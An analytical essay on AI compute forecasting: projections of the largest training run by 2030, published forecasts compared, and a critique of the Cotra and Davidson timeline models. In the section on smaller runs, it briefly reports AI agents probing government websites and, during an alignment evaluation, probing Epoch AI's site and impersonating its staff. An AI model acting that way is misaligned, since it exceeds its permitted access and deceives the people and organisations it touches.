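Long before any cap binds, a lack of experiments could slow algorithmic progress, because developers find better methods mostly by trying them. The Jones equation shows how strong the effect could be if compute were the only input to research. Suppose a developer's experimental compute has been growing 4× a year, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, and efficiency has been growing steadily at 3×. In steady growth λ/β is the ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, which here is about 0.79. Now suppose spending reaches its ceiling and compute grows only 1.44× a year. With β equal to 1:

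| Years after compute slows | Growth in efficiency at that point | Total gain since the slowdown | Total gain if 3× a year had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9× a year | 2.3× | 3× |
| 2 | 1.6× a year | 4× | 9× |
| 5 | 1.4× a year | 13× | 243× |
| 10 | 1.35× a year | 66× | 59,000× |

The growth rate settles at about 1.33× a year, so progress would reach a three-OOM cap after 19 years instead of six. Halving both β and λ slows the adjustment without changing the final rate, and raises the ten-year gain from 66× to about 180×. In both cases, the slowdown in compute reduces the ten-year gain far more than the cap would have.

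The weak point is the assumption that only compute matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds human researchers in an appendix, and its main version assumes that AI systems could not keep accelerating software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they might. It accepts that fixed compute limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and that training each new generation of models could take months. But better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If a new method reaches a given performance with a third of the FLOP, the same chips can run three times as many tests at that level.

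This reply works best for experiments that can stay small. If a method must be tested close to the size of the largest run, and developers use each efficiency gain to make that run more capable, the number of tests does not rise. A shortage of compute also changes what researchers work on. One tournament team argued that efficiency would become more important as growing models reached the limits of available compute. A developer that can no longer improve its models by adding compute has more reason to look for ways to use less.

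It is hard to tell from past data how much each input contributes to algorithmic progress, because compute, research staff and money all grew quickly together over the past decade. A model in which all progress comes from experiments and one in which much of it comes from researchers can both fit that history. Their predictions differ only when one input slows and the others do not. Until then, the effect of a compute slowdown on algorithmic progress could be anywhere from almost nothing to the effect shown in the table above.

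## How large could the largest training run be in 2030?

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. A projection to January 2030 covers four and a half years:

**FLOP in January 2030 = 5e26 × (yearly growth factor)^4.5**

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. If that rate continues, the largest run will grow about 1,400-fold to 7e29 FLOP by 2030. The ends of the estimate's 90% interval, 4× and 6× a year, give 2.6e29 and 1.6e30 FLOP.

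Growth of 2.5× a year is a reasonable slow case. The compute used in the largest training run has grown at about that rate since GPT-4, if no developer has secretly used more compute than Grok 4. Sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, have grown about as fast, so the largest run would keep growing at roughly this rate if it took a constant share of the world's chips. At 2.5× a year, it would reach 3e28 FLOP in 2030, 23 times less than on the fast path.

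| January 2030 | 5× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 7e29 | 3e28 |
| Effective compute if algorithms improve 3× a year (mid-2025 FLOP) | 1e32 | 4e30 |
| Effective compute if algorithms improve 6× a year (mid-2025 FLOP) | 2e33 | 1e32 |
| Amortised cost of the run | $150 billion | $7 billion |
| H100-equivalents needed for nine months | 75 million | 3.3 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $440 billion to $1 trillion | $20 billion to $45 billion |
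| Power | 25–35 GW | 1.1–1.5 GW |

Effective compute reaches 1e32 with either fast hardware growth (5×) and slow algorithmic progress (3×) or slow hardware growth (2.5×) and fast algorithmic progress (6×), because both pairs multiply to 15×. The second combination is less likely because algorithmic progress depends partly on compute.

The required growth rate also depends on the start date. If no training run had used more compute than Grok 4 by the end of 2026, the largest run would have to grow 11× a year for three years to reach 7e29 FLOP, and 4× a year to reach even 3e28 FLOP.

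### Money, chips and power

The projected cost of the run is based on Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million and the assumption that FLOP per dollar improves 1.4× a year. On the fast path, the run would cost $150 billion, which is about half of Cotra's spending ceiling and close to the median ceiling in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

The other rows assume a nine-month run at 40% utilisation, in which one H100-equivalent performs about 9.4e21 FLOP. The cluster's cost range comes from projecting the 2025 costs of H100 and GB300 systems to 2029, with FLOP per dollar improving 1.4× a year. At the top of the range, the cluster for one run would cost as much as all AI capital spending worldwide in 2026.

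Power per H100-equivalent falls from about 1,260 watts for Grok 4 to 330 watts by 2029 if energy efficiency improves 40% a year, Rahman's figure, or to 470 watts if it improves 28% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Training one model on the fast path would then need power equal to 5% to 7% of average US electricity generation in 2023.

The slow path looks easier. Its $7 billion is about 14% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Epoch AI projects that a single Meta data centre, Hyperion, will hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is enough for the whole run two years before 2030. A developer still on the slow path in 2030 would probably have chosen to use its chips for something else.

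For the fast path, the share of the world's chips it needs is a bigger problem than the money. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5× a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 550 million midway through the run, in August 2029, and the run would take 14% of it. If chip production slows after 2027, as Dean expects, the stock would be nearer 310 million and the share about 24%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while running.

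These shares are for a nine-month run, but recent frontier runs have settled at around two months, according to the same Epoch AI report. A two-month run of 7e29 FLOP would need about 340 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire stock if production slows as Dean expects.

### What published forecasts give

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, looks for physical limits and leaves aside whether anyone would pay. For each possible bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated the supply available by 2030 and the largest run it would allow:

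| Bottleneck | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power spread across US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips for one developer's training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. Reaching that size from Grok 4 would require training compute to grow 3.8× a year.

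The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4e25 FLOP and a 27-megawatt cluster. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW. Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have about 90 GW of capacity in 2030, with 30 GW left for AI. It guessed that the largest company would hold a third of that and could give 80% of its share to one run, so the run could draw 8 GW.

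That supply estimate now looks low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If the forecast holds, one company will have more power in 2027 than Epoch AI expected the largest run to get in 2030. However, the assumption that a developer would devote 80% of its capacity to one run looks too high, which partly offsets the low supply estimate.

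Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extrapolates trends instead. It projects a run of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, on a cluster costing about $200 billion and drawing about 10 GW. It also projects that the largest models will use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest. A thousand times Grok 4's compute would be 5e29 FLOP, and the two projections match only if the starting point is about 1e26 FLOP, so 1e29 is best read as an order of magnitude. The cluster would draw more than three times as much power per FLOP as the one in the 2024 study, probably mostly because the run would be shorter than the roughly seven months assumed there.

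Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range for the cost of the largest cluster. In its median scenario, investment keeps growing at its historical rate of about 3× a year and the cost reaches $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation soon and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion. At the hardware prices and run length used above, $30 billion buys 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP, $200 billion buys 1.4e29 to 3e29, and $1 trillion buys 7e29 to 1.6e30.

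Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* ends in December 2027, when the leading company has about 20 million H100-equivalents and uses about a fifth of them for training runs. An eight-month run on that share would reach 2e28 to 3e28 FLOP, depending on how many of the chips were in place when it started. Applying the growth path in *Slowdown After 2028* to GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP gives 4e28 in 2028 and 8e28 in 2030.

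| Forecast | Published | Method | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, physical limits | August 2024 | Tightest of several supply limits | 2e29 by 2030 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Chip production × company's share × training share | 2e28 to 3e28 at the end of 2027 (derived) |
| Epoch AI, conservative scenario | May 2025 | Investment levels off | 2e28 to 5e28 in 2030 (derived) |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | May 2025 | Investment grows about 3× a year | 1.4e29 to 3e29 in 2030 (derived) |
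| Epoch AI, aggressive scenario | May 2025 | Investors expect widespread automation | 7e29 to 1.6e30 in 2030 (derived) |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | Cluster budgets stop growing around 2028 | 8e28 in 2030 (derived) |
| Epoch AI, trend extrapolation | September 2025 | Compute grows 4–5× a year | 1e29 by 2030 |

Most central estimates fall between 1e29 and 3e29 FLOP, which implies growth of about 3.2× to 4.1× a year from Grok 4. Several of these forecasts come from the same institute and use the same historical data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. "By 2030" could also mean the start or the end of the year, and at 5× annual growth the largest run would be five times larger at the end.

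### Where the forecasts differ

The three Epoch AI scenarios differ in how much is invested. The trillion-dollar cluster costs 33 times as much as the $30 billion one, and the difference depends almost entirely on how much investors come to believe AI will earn. Epoch AI lowered its initial investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that all the projected training runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power in 2030.

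The conservative scenario may already be out of date. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026 holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $34 billion to $79 billion at 2025 hardware prices. That exceeds the conservative scenario's figure for 2030. The scenario could still be right about training if owners use most of the capacity at such sites to serve customers. Further growth has also become harder to finance. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

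The share of compute given to one run is harder to judge. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI allowed a single run to use 26% of US AI capacity (a third multiplied by 80%). In Dean's projection, the leading company uses about a fifth of its compute for training runs. OpenAI's largest run of 2024 took about 6% of its compute spending for the year, but a larger share while it was running. Epoch AI has separately estimated that training, experiments and inference each account for about a third of AI's power use. The training third covers every run, so it doesn't show how much the largest one gets.

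The limit for a run on one site also depends on how quickly companies build data centres. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If it kept doubling at that pace from Hyperion's planned size, one site would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents in April 2029, enough for a nine-month run of 1.5e29 FLOP. But the plans Epoch AI lists for mid-2026 to January 2028 imply a doubling about every ten months. A run near 7e29 FLOP would almost certainly need several sites.

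Data could hold back the fast path if supply is near the low end of estimates. In the 2024 study, the compute a developer can use rises roughly with the square of the available data, because more data supports a proportionally larger model as well as more training. By that relationship, 7e29 FLOP would take about 1.4 quadrillion tokens, over three times the low estimate of the available supply. Reinforcement learning eases this limit. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and Epoch AI reports that training on them generated trillions more.

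Latency limits training runs in a way that more money cannot easily fix. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and the minimum time per pass grows with model size. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size extra text adds little, so larger runs need more sequential steps. Epoch AI's 2024 range for this limit starts at 3e30 FLOP, above even the fast path. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the latency limit at 2e31 FLOP. It also estimates that moving data around the cluster becomes a bottleneck beyond 2e28 FLOP. Very large batches might overcome that bottleneck, so runs above 2e28 FLOP may be possible, though harder to engineer.

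### Why developers might train smaller models than they can afford

All of these calculations give the largest run a developer could do, but a leading company may choose a smaller one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If that continues, the largest run could stay well below the limits for years. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses only about 20% of its compute for training runs by the end of 2027. About 35% goes to research experiments, 20% to generating training data and 20% to outside customers. Counting the compute used to generate that data as part of the training run would roughly double the run's size.

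Serving users also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI expects this to limit training only a little, because a better-trained model needs less inference compute to reach the same quality. In its example, a lab uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. Training with ten times as much compute would let it cut inference to 10 units, for a total of 20 instead of 101. A lab therefore gets the most from its chips by keeping training and inference compute within the same order of magnitude.

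The argument is sound as long as the trade-off continues, but it concerns total training compute, which a lab could split among several smaller models. It also doesn't help a lab whose customers are waiting and whose next model is a year away. Better inference hardware may relieve some of the pressure. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6×.

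In 2026, safety concerns also led developers to hold back training runs they could afford. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

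Pauses of this length have little effect on a projection to 2030. If a two-week delay shifted the whole 5× trend back, the largest run at any later date would be about 6% smaller. A six-month delay would make it 2.2 times smaller, and a year's delay five times smaller. These figures probably overstate the lasting effect of a short pause, because chips keep arriving while training is stopped, and the next run can use all of them.

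Only part of what followed the September pause is public. Epoch AI's *Publications* page shows that by 17 November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so both companies were still producing new models. Neither model's training compute is public, and OpenAI could have done most of GPT-6.2's training before the pause. Safety problems have also continued. In October, AI agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

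A longer or wider restriction would matter much more. If developers kept the largest run at 5e26 FLOP until January 2028 and then let it grow 5× a year, it would reach only 1.3e28 FLOP by January 2030, less than half the slow path's figure. But the chips would still exist, so if developers then dropped the restriction, one of them could jump most of the way to the size its hardware allowed in a single run. A forecaster who expects a pause should therefore also allow for a sudden rise when it ends.

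## Which input matters most to the result?

An input matters in proportion to how uncertain its growth rate is and how many years it can grow before reaching a limit. Over the next five years, algorithmic progress is the largest source of uncertainty in effective compute, and spending is the largest in physical compute. Over several decades the ranking changes, because spending and algorithmic progress may reach their limits while hardware price-performance keeps improving.

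### A five-year comparison

The table puts the three inputs on one scale, the orders of magnitude that each adds over five years:

| Input | Yearly growth | OOMs after five years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2–4× | 1.5–3.0 | 1.5 |
| Price-performance | 1.3–1.5× | 0.6–0.9 | 0.3 |
| Algorithms | 2–6× | 1.5–3.9 | 2.4 |

The ranges are illustrative and cover most of the published estimates. Setting every input low and then every input high gives totals 4.2 orders of magnitude apart, but three independent errors would rarely all fall on the same side. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined spread is about 2.8 orders of magnitude. Each variance is proportional to the square of the input's spread, so algorithms account for about 71% of the variance in effective compute, spending for 28% and price-performance for 1%. For physical compute, spending accounts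 for 96% of the variance.

Uncertainty about the starting point adds the same spread to the projection at any horizon. If the estimate of Grok 4's training compute could be off by a factor of two either way, that spread is 0.6 orders of magnitude, twice what price-performance adds over five years.

The errors are probably correlated. If more spending also pays for more experiments, fast spending growth and fast algorithmic progress will tend to occur together. A correlation of 0.5 between the two raises the combined spread from 2.8 to 3.4 OOMs.

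Under Ho and colleagues' 2025 method, underestimating compute growth leads to overestimating algorithmic progress, because algorithms are assigned whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. The method implies that effective compute grew about 26× a year, whether the estimates are 5× for compute and 5.3× for algorithms or 2.5× for compute and 11× for algorithms. Combining the low compute figure with the low algorithmic figure gives 13× a year, half the implied rate, so both figures should come from the same set of estimates.

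### How limits change the ranking

The next table shows the spread at longer horizons. The projections start from Grok 4's cost of $490 million in 2025. Spending growth stops abruptly at 1% of US GDP, a ceiling that rises 3% a year. Algorithmic progress is capped at 5.2 OOMs, the median in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

| Spread between the low and high rates, in OOMs | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
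|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, no ceiling | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Spending, with the ceiling | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Price-performance | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Algorithms, no cap | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Algorithms, with the cap | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0 |

After ten years, spending has reached the ceiling whether it grew 2× or 4× a year, so its growth rate no longer affects the result. After twenty years, the same is true of algorithmic progress. Price-performance, which mattered least at first, is then the only growth rate that still affects the result, even though it is no more uncertain per year than before.

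Over twenty years, the uncertainty is mainly about how high the limits are. In the Direct Approach model, the 80% range spans 2.0 OOMs for the spending ceiling and 9.8 for the algorithmic cap, which comes from a staff poll. The algorithmic cap therefore matters most.

### What Cotra and Davidson got wrong

Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of all the inputs. She used her judgement to lengthen Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time to between two and three and a half years. Astral Codex Ten quotes her warning that some readers would reasonably adjust it the other way.

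Later estimates of algorithmic progress were about 3× a year, which compounds to 243× over five years. Hernandez and Brown's rate gives 13× over the same period, and 1.3× a year, roughly the middle of Cotra's range, gives 3.7×. Measured in logarithms, about two-thirds of Cotra's shortfall came from starting with Hernandez and Brown's rate and one-third from lengthening their halving time.

Cotra's rate could still prove right, because it was for a transformative model that nobody has built, while the later estimates measure progress on existing tasks.

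In a 2025 review of Davidson's model, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown about 10.7× a year, combining 3.6× growth in physical compute with 3.0× growth in algorithmic efficiency. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. Over five years, the difference between 10.7× and 3.6× compounds to a factor of about 230.

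A 2025 update of Davidson's model compares about 12× with 2.5×, which compounds to about 2,500. The two measured figures both use 3× for algorithms, but 12× assumes that physical compute grows at least 4× a year instead of 3.6×. With the 5× growth in physical compute on Epoch AI's current dashboard, the total would be 15×.

The two expected figures differ more. The 2.5× comes from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for training grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%. Together these multiply to 1.9× a year. Algorithmic progress multiplies that by about 1.2, and slow hardware improvement accounts for the rest. Cotra's rates after 2025 give nearly the same total, about 2.3× to 2.6×.

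She forecast faster spending growth before 2025, from a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 to one costing $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.4× a year. With her rates for hardware and algorithms, effective compute would have grown about 4× a year, so 3.6× may describe the scale-up and 2.5× the period after it. The 3.6× may also be a mistake, since Astral Codex Ten gives the same number for measured growth in physical compute.

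On a log scale, algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the error against a 3.6× baseline, but only a little over half against a 2.5× baseline. In the second case, faster growth in physical compute explains the rest.

### How far the arrival date moved

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives artificial general intelligence in 2030, compared with Davidson's median of 2043. Astral Codex Ten presents this as the effect of better estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. The detailed update shows that faster growth in the inputs accounts for only part of such a change:

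| Change to Davidson's interactive model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The update lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 methods. It assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute full automation would take. The 2.5% figure is a judgement, and it moved the date more than all the new data on spending, chips and algorithms.

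Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, so users can't enter a rate such as 3× a year directly. The update instead made research staff and experimental compute grow 2.4× a year. Each doubling of these inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows about 3× a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Slower growth in effort with higher returns could have produced the same progress, but would lead to a different forecast once growth in effort slowed.

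Some inputs had little effect on the result. For example, raising the growth of chip spending from 19% to 40% a year for the period after investors recognise AI's potential brought the fast phase of automation forward by only about four months.

Faster growth also shortens the transition between partial and full automation. In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the gap between the two is four orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes ten years with growth of 2.5× a year and 3.7 years with growth of 12×, not counting any help from AI systems.

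Astral Codex Ten also suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. This is doubtful, because her model also caps the total gain. Take her medium-horizon hypothesis, which requires 3e34 FLOP with 2020 methods and allows three OOMs of improvement. Her figures for 2025, $1 billion and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, buy 4e26 FLOP. Extending her growth rates, with an abrupt stop at each limit, gives the year when such a run becomes affordable:

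| Algorithmic progress | With Cotra's cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years, as she assumed | 2044 | 2042 |
| 3× a year | 2044 | 2032 |

Under this hypothesis, faster progress alone has almost no effect on the date, because efficiency reaches the cap before 2044 at either rate. Removing the cap but keeping her original rate brings the date forward by two years, and making both changes brings it forward by twelve. Her error was therefore in the rate and the cap together.

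### Were the spending forecasts about right?

Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra and Davidson with being close on spending. That is fair for Cotra's 2025 forecast of $1 billion, since Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, about half that amount. But she expected spending to rise too quickly at first. She forecast a run of at least $80 million by the end of 2021, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million.

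Cotra's spending growth rate after 2025 is harder to defend. She assumes spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.4× a year, while training costs have grown 3.5× a year since 2020. Davidson's 1.9× is also well below the trend. Cotra's rate for spending is too low by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year and her rate for algorithmic progress by 0.33 to 0.39, so the two errors are about the same size.

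Astral Codex Ten probably found a smaller error because Crox's breakdown counts the length of training runs separately, and it notes that both forecasters ignored run length. But Cotra forecast the dollar cost of a run, which already rises with its length. If physical compute grew 3.6× a year and price-performance 1.4×, the cost of a run grew about 2.6× a year. That is close to the 2.4× she forecast for the scale-up to 2025 and nearly twice her rate for later years.

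Recent evidence on her later rate is mixed. On her path, the largest run would cost about $1.6 billion in late 2026, more than three times the largest published estimate for any run. On the 3.5× trend, it would cost nearly $3 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows what the largest run of 2026 cost, but company totals suggest rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose roughly 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of its largest run would have risen just as fast if the run's share of that spending had stayed constant, but the share may have fallen.

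Cotra's rate was also an average for 2025 to 2040, and growth of 3.5× a year would reach her ceiling in 2029. If spending rises quickly and then stalls, her figure for 2040 could be accurate while her figures for earlier years are far too low.

### Testing the inputs with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the same inputs by replacing Cotra's numbers with those from its 2022 tournament. Between 31 and 32 superforecasters answered each of the three relevant questions. The institute kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required, because the tournament had not asked about it, and changed only spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Hadshar reports how this changed the probability that developers could afford the compute for a transformative model:

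| Inputs to Cotra's model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows combine the ends of the superforecasters' ranges, so they correspond to a 90% interval around the group's median. Spending growth caused the largest part of the difference, followed by how fast compute prices would fall.

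By 2050, Cotra's spending path reaches about $500 billion and the superforecasters' path reaches about $300 million, a gap of 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The superforecasters' lower starting point accounts for 1.5 OOMs of this, and their slower growth accounts for the rest. The forecasts of computation per dollar differ by 1.8 OOMs in 2050. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years.

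The algorithmic input hardly affected the result. When the institute lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to 2.72 years, to allow for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI, the output did not change significantly. Cotra's caps probably explain this, since even at the slower rate efficiency improves by three orders of magnitude in 27 years, long before 2090.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar then repeated the test with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model:

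| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic growth, OOMs per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 90% intervals, so they are not exactly comparable. Spending growth again made the largest difference, with algorithmic progress close behind. The superforecasters expected image-recognition efficiency to improve faster than Cotra did but more slowly than Epoch AI did, so their answers brought the date forward in Cotra's model and pushed it back in Epoch AI's.

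In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. The survey defined it as a year in which world output grows more than 15% above its previous peak. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% and Epoch AI's gives 53%, so most of their disagreement with these models lies outside the supply of compute.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

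By 2026, events had overtaken several inputs on both sides:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: the largest run costs $35 million by the end of 2024 | GPT-4 cost about $40 million, in March 2023 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: the largest run costs about $300 million in 2050 | Grok 4 cost about $490 million, in 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a dollar buys 7e17 FLOP in 2024, at a chip's retail price | An H100 at its 2025 price gives about 4.8e18 |
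| Epoch AI, early 2023: spending grows 1.3–1.9× a year | Epoch AI raised the range to 2.5–3.5× that October |
| Cotra, 2020: algorithms halve the compute required every 2–3.5 years | Studies of language models found a halving in 4 to 8 months |

The superforecasters' spending forecast was the worst of these, although they made it in 2022, two years after Cotra's, for a date only two years away. One team noted at the time that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, far below the trend OpenAI had described in 2018, and concluded that costs had flattened. The team was right that the old trend had broken, but costs were still rising, only more slowly.

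Hadshar also found that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. These misses make the 2090 median a poor forecast, but they don't undermine the sensitivity test, which only measures how far the result moves when an input changes.

### Why the two tests name different inputs

Crox's comparison points to algorithms, and the tournament test points to spending and hardware prices. The two are consistent, because each test shows the effect of an input multiplied by the disagreement about it:

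**change in the projection = difference between the two yearly rates × years the input grows**

| OOMs per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Price-performance | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Algorithms | 0.09–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Cotra and the superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates of algorithmic progress, so replacing one with the other could not show how much that input mattered. Both estimates were far below the recent trend, so they may share an error, which has to be found by comparing them with data rather than with each other.

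The horizons also differ. Crox compared growth rates over a few years, when no limit applied. The tournament test ran to 2100, long enough for algorithms to reach Cotra's caps and for a small difference in hardware prices to accumulate. The gap of 0.05 OOMs a year in price-performance adds up to about three OOMs over 65 years, but only 0.25 OOMs in a forecast to 2030. Nostalgebraist's argument that Cotra's forecast depended on Moore's law applies to the longer horizon.

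### Did fixed growth rates make the model overconfident?

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra entered a single number for each supply input. Her range for the compute required covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the final probabilities don't reflect any uncertainty about prices, algorithms or spending. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, made the same criticism and added that the rates should be able to change over time.

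Adding a range around each rate would have changed the near-term result less than shifting the central estimates of supply by a similar amount, because the compute requirement was already so uncertain. Suppose the requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, which puts 95% of it within a span of 20 OOMs. Cotra's 8% chance by 2030 then means that the available compute is about 7 OOMs below the median requirement. Adding independent uncertainty in supply, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, raises the 8% to about 10%. Moving the supply estimate up by 2 OOMs instead raises it to 16%.

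The added uncertainty would also make both very early and very late dates more likely. According to the critique, its changes would make Cotra's forecast later and more uncertain. The delay comes mainly from its forecast of slower chip progress, not from using ranges. A reader replied that ranges should also raise the probability of an early date, and the calculation above supports this. If the uncertainty in supply grew to 4 orders of magnitude by 2100, the chance that developers still could not afford a transformative model would rise from 22% to about 27%.

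The spread of results also depends on whether each simulated future keeps one growth rate or draws a new one every year. The Direct Approach model keeps one rate, so its uncertainty grows in proportion to time. If the rate were redrawn every year, high and low years would partly cancel, and the uncertainty would grow only with the square root of time. For algorithmic progress of 2× to 6× a year, this would shrink the spread after twenty years from 9.5 orders of magnitude to 2.1. Redrawing suits real variation from year to year, but today's uncertainty is mostly ignorance about the true trend, so keeping one rate, with its wider spread, is safer.

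Cotra published a sensitivity analysis and a spreadsheet that let readers change her numbers, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Astral Codex Ten suggests that replacing her single values with distributions might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input. That would work only if the cap varied along with the rate. In the medium-horizon example, changing one at a time has effects of zero and two years, while changing both has an effect of twelve years.
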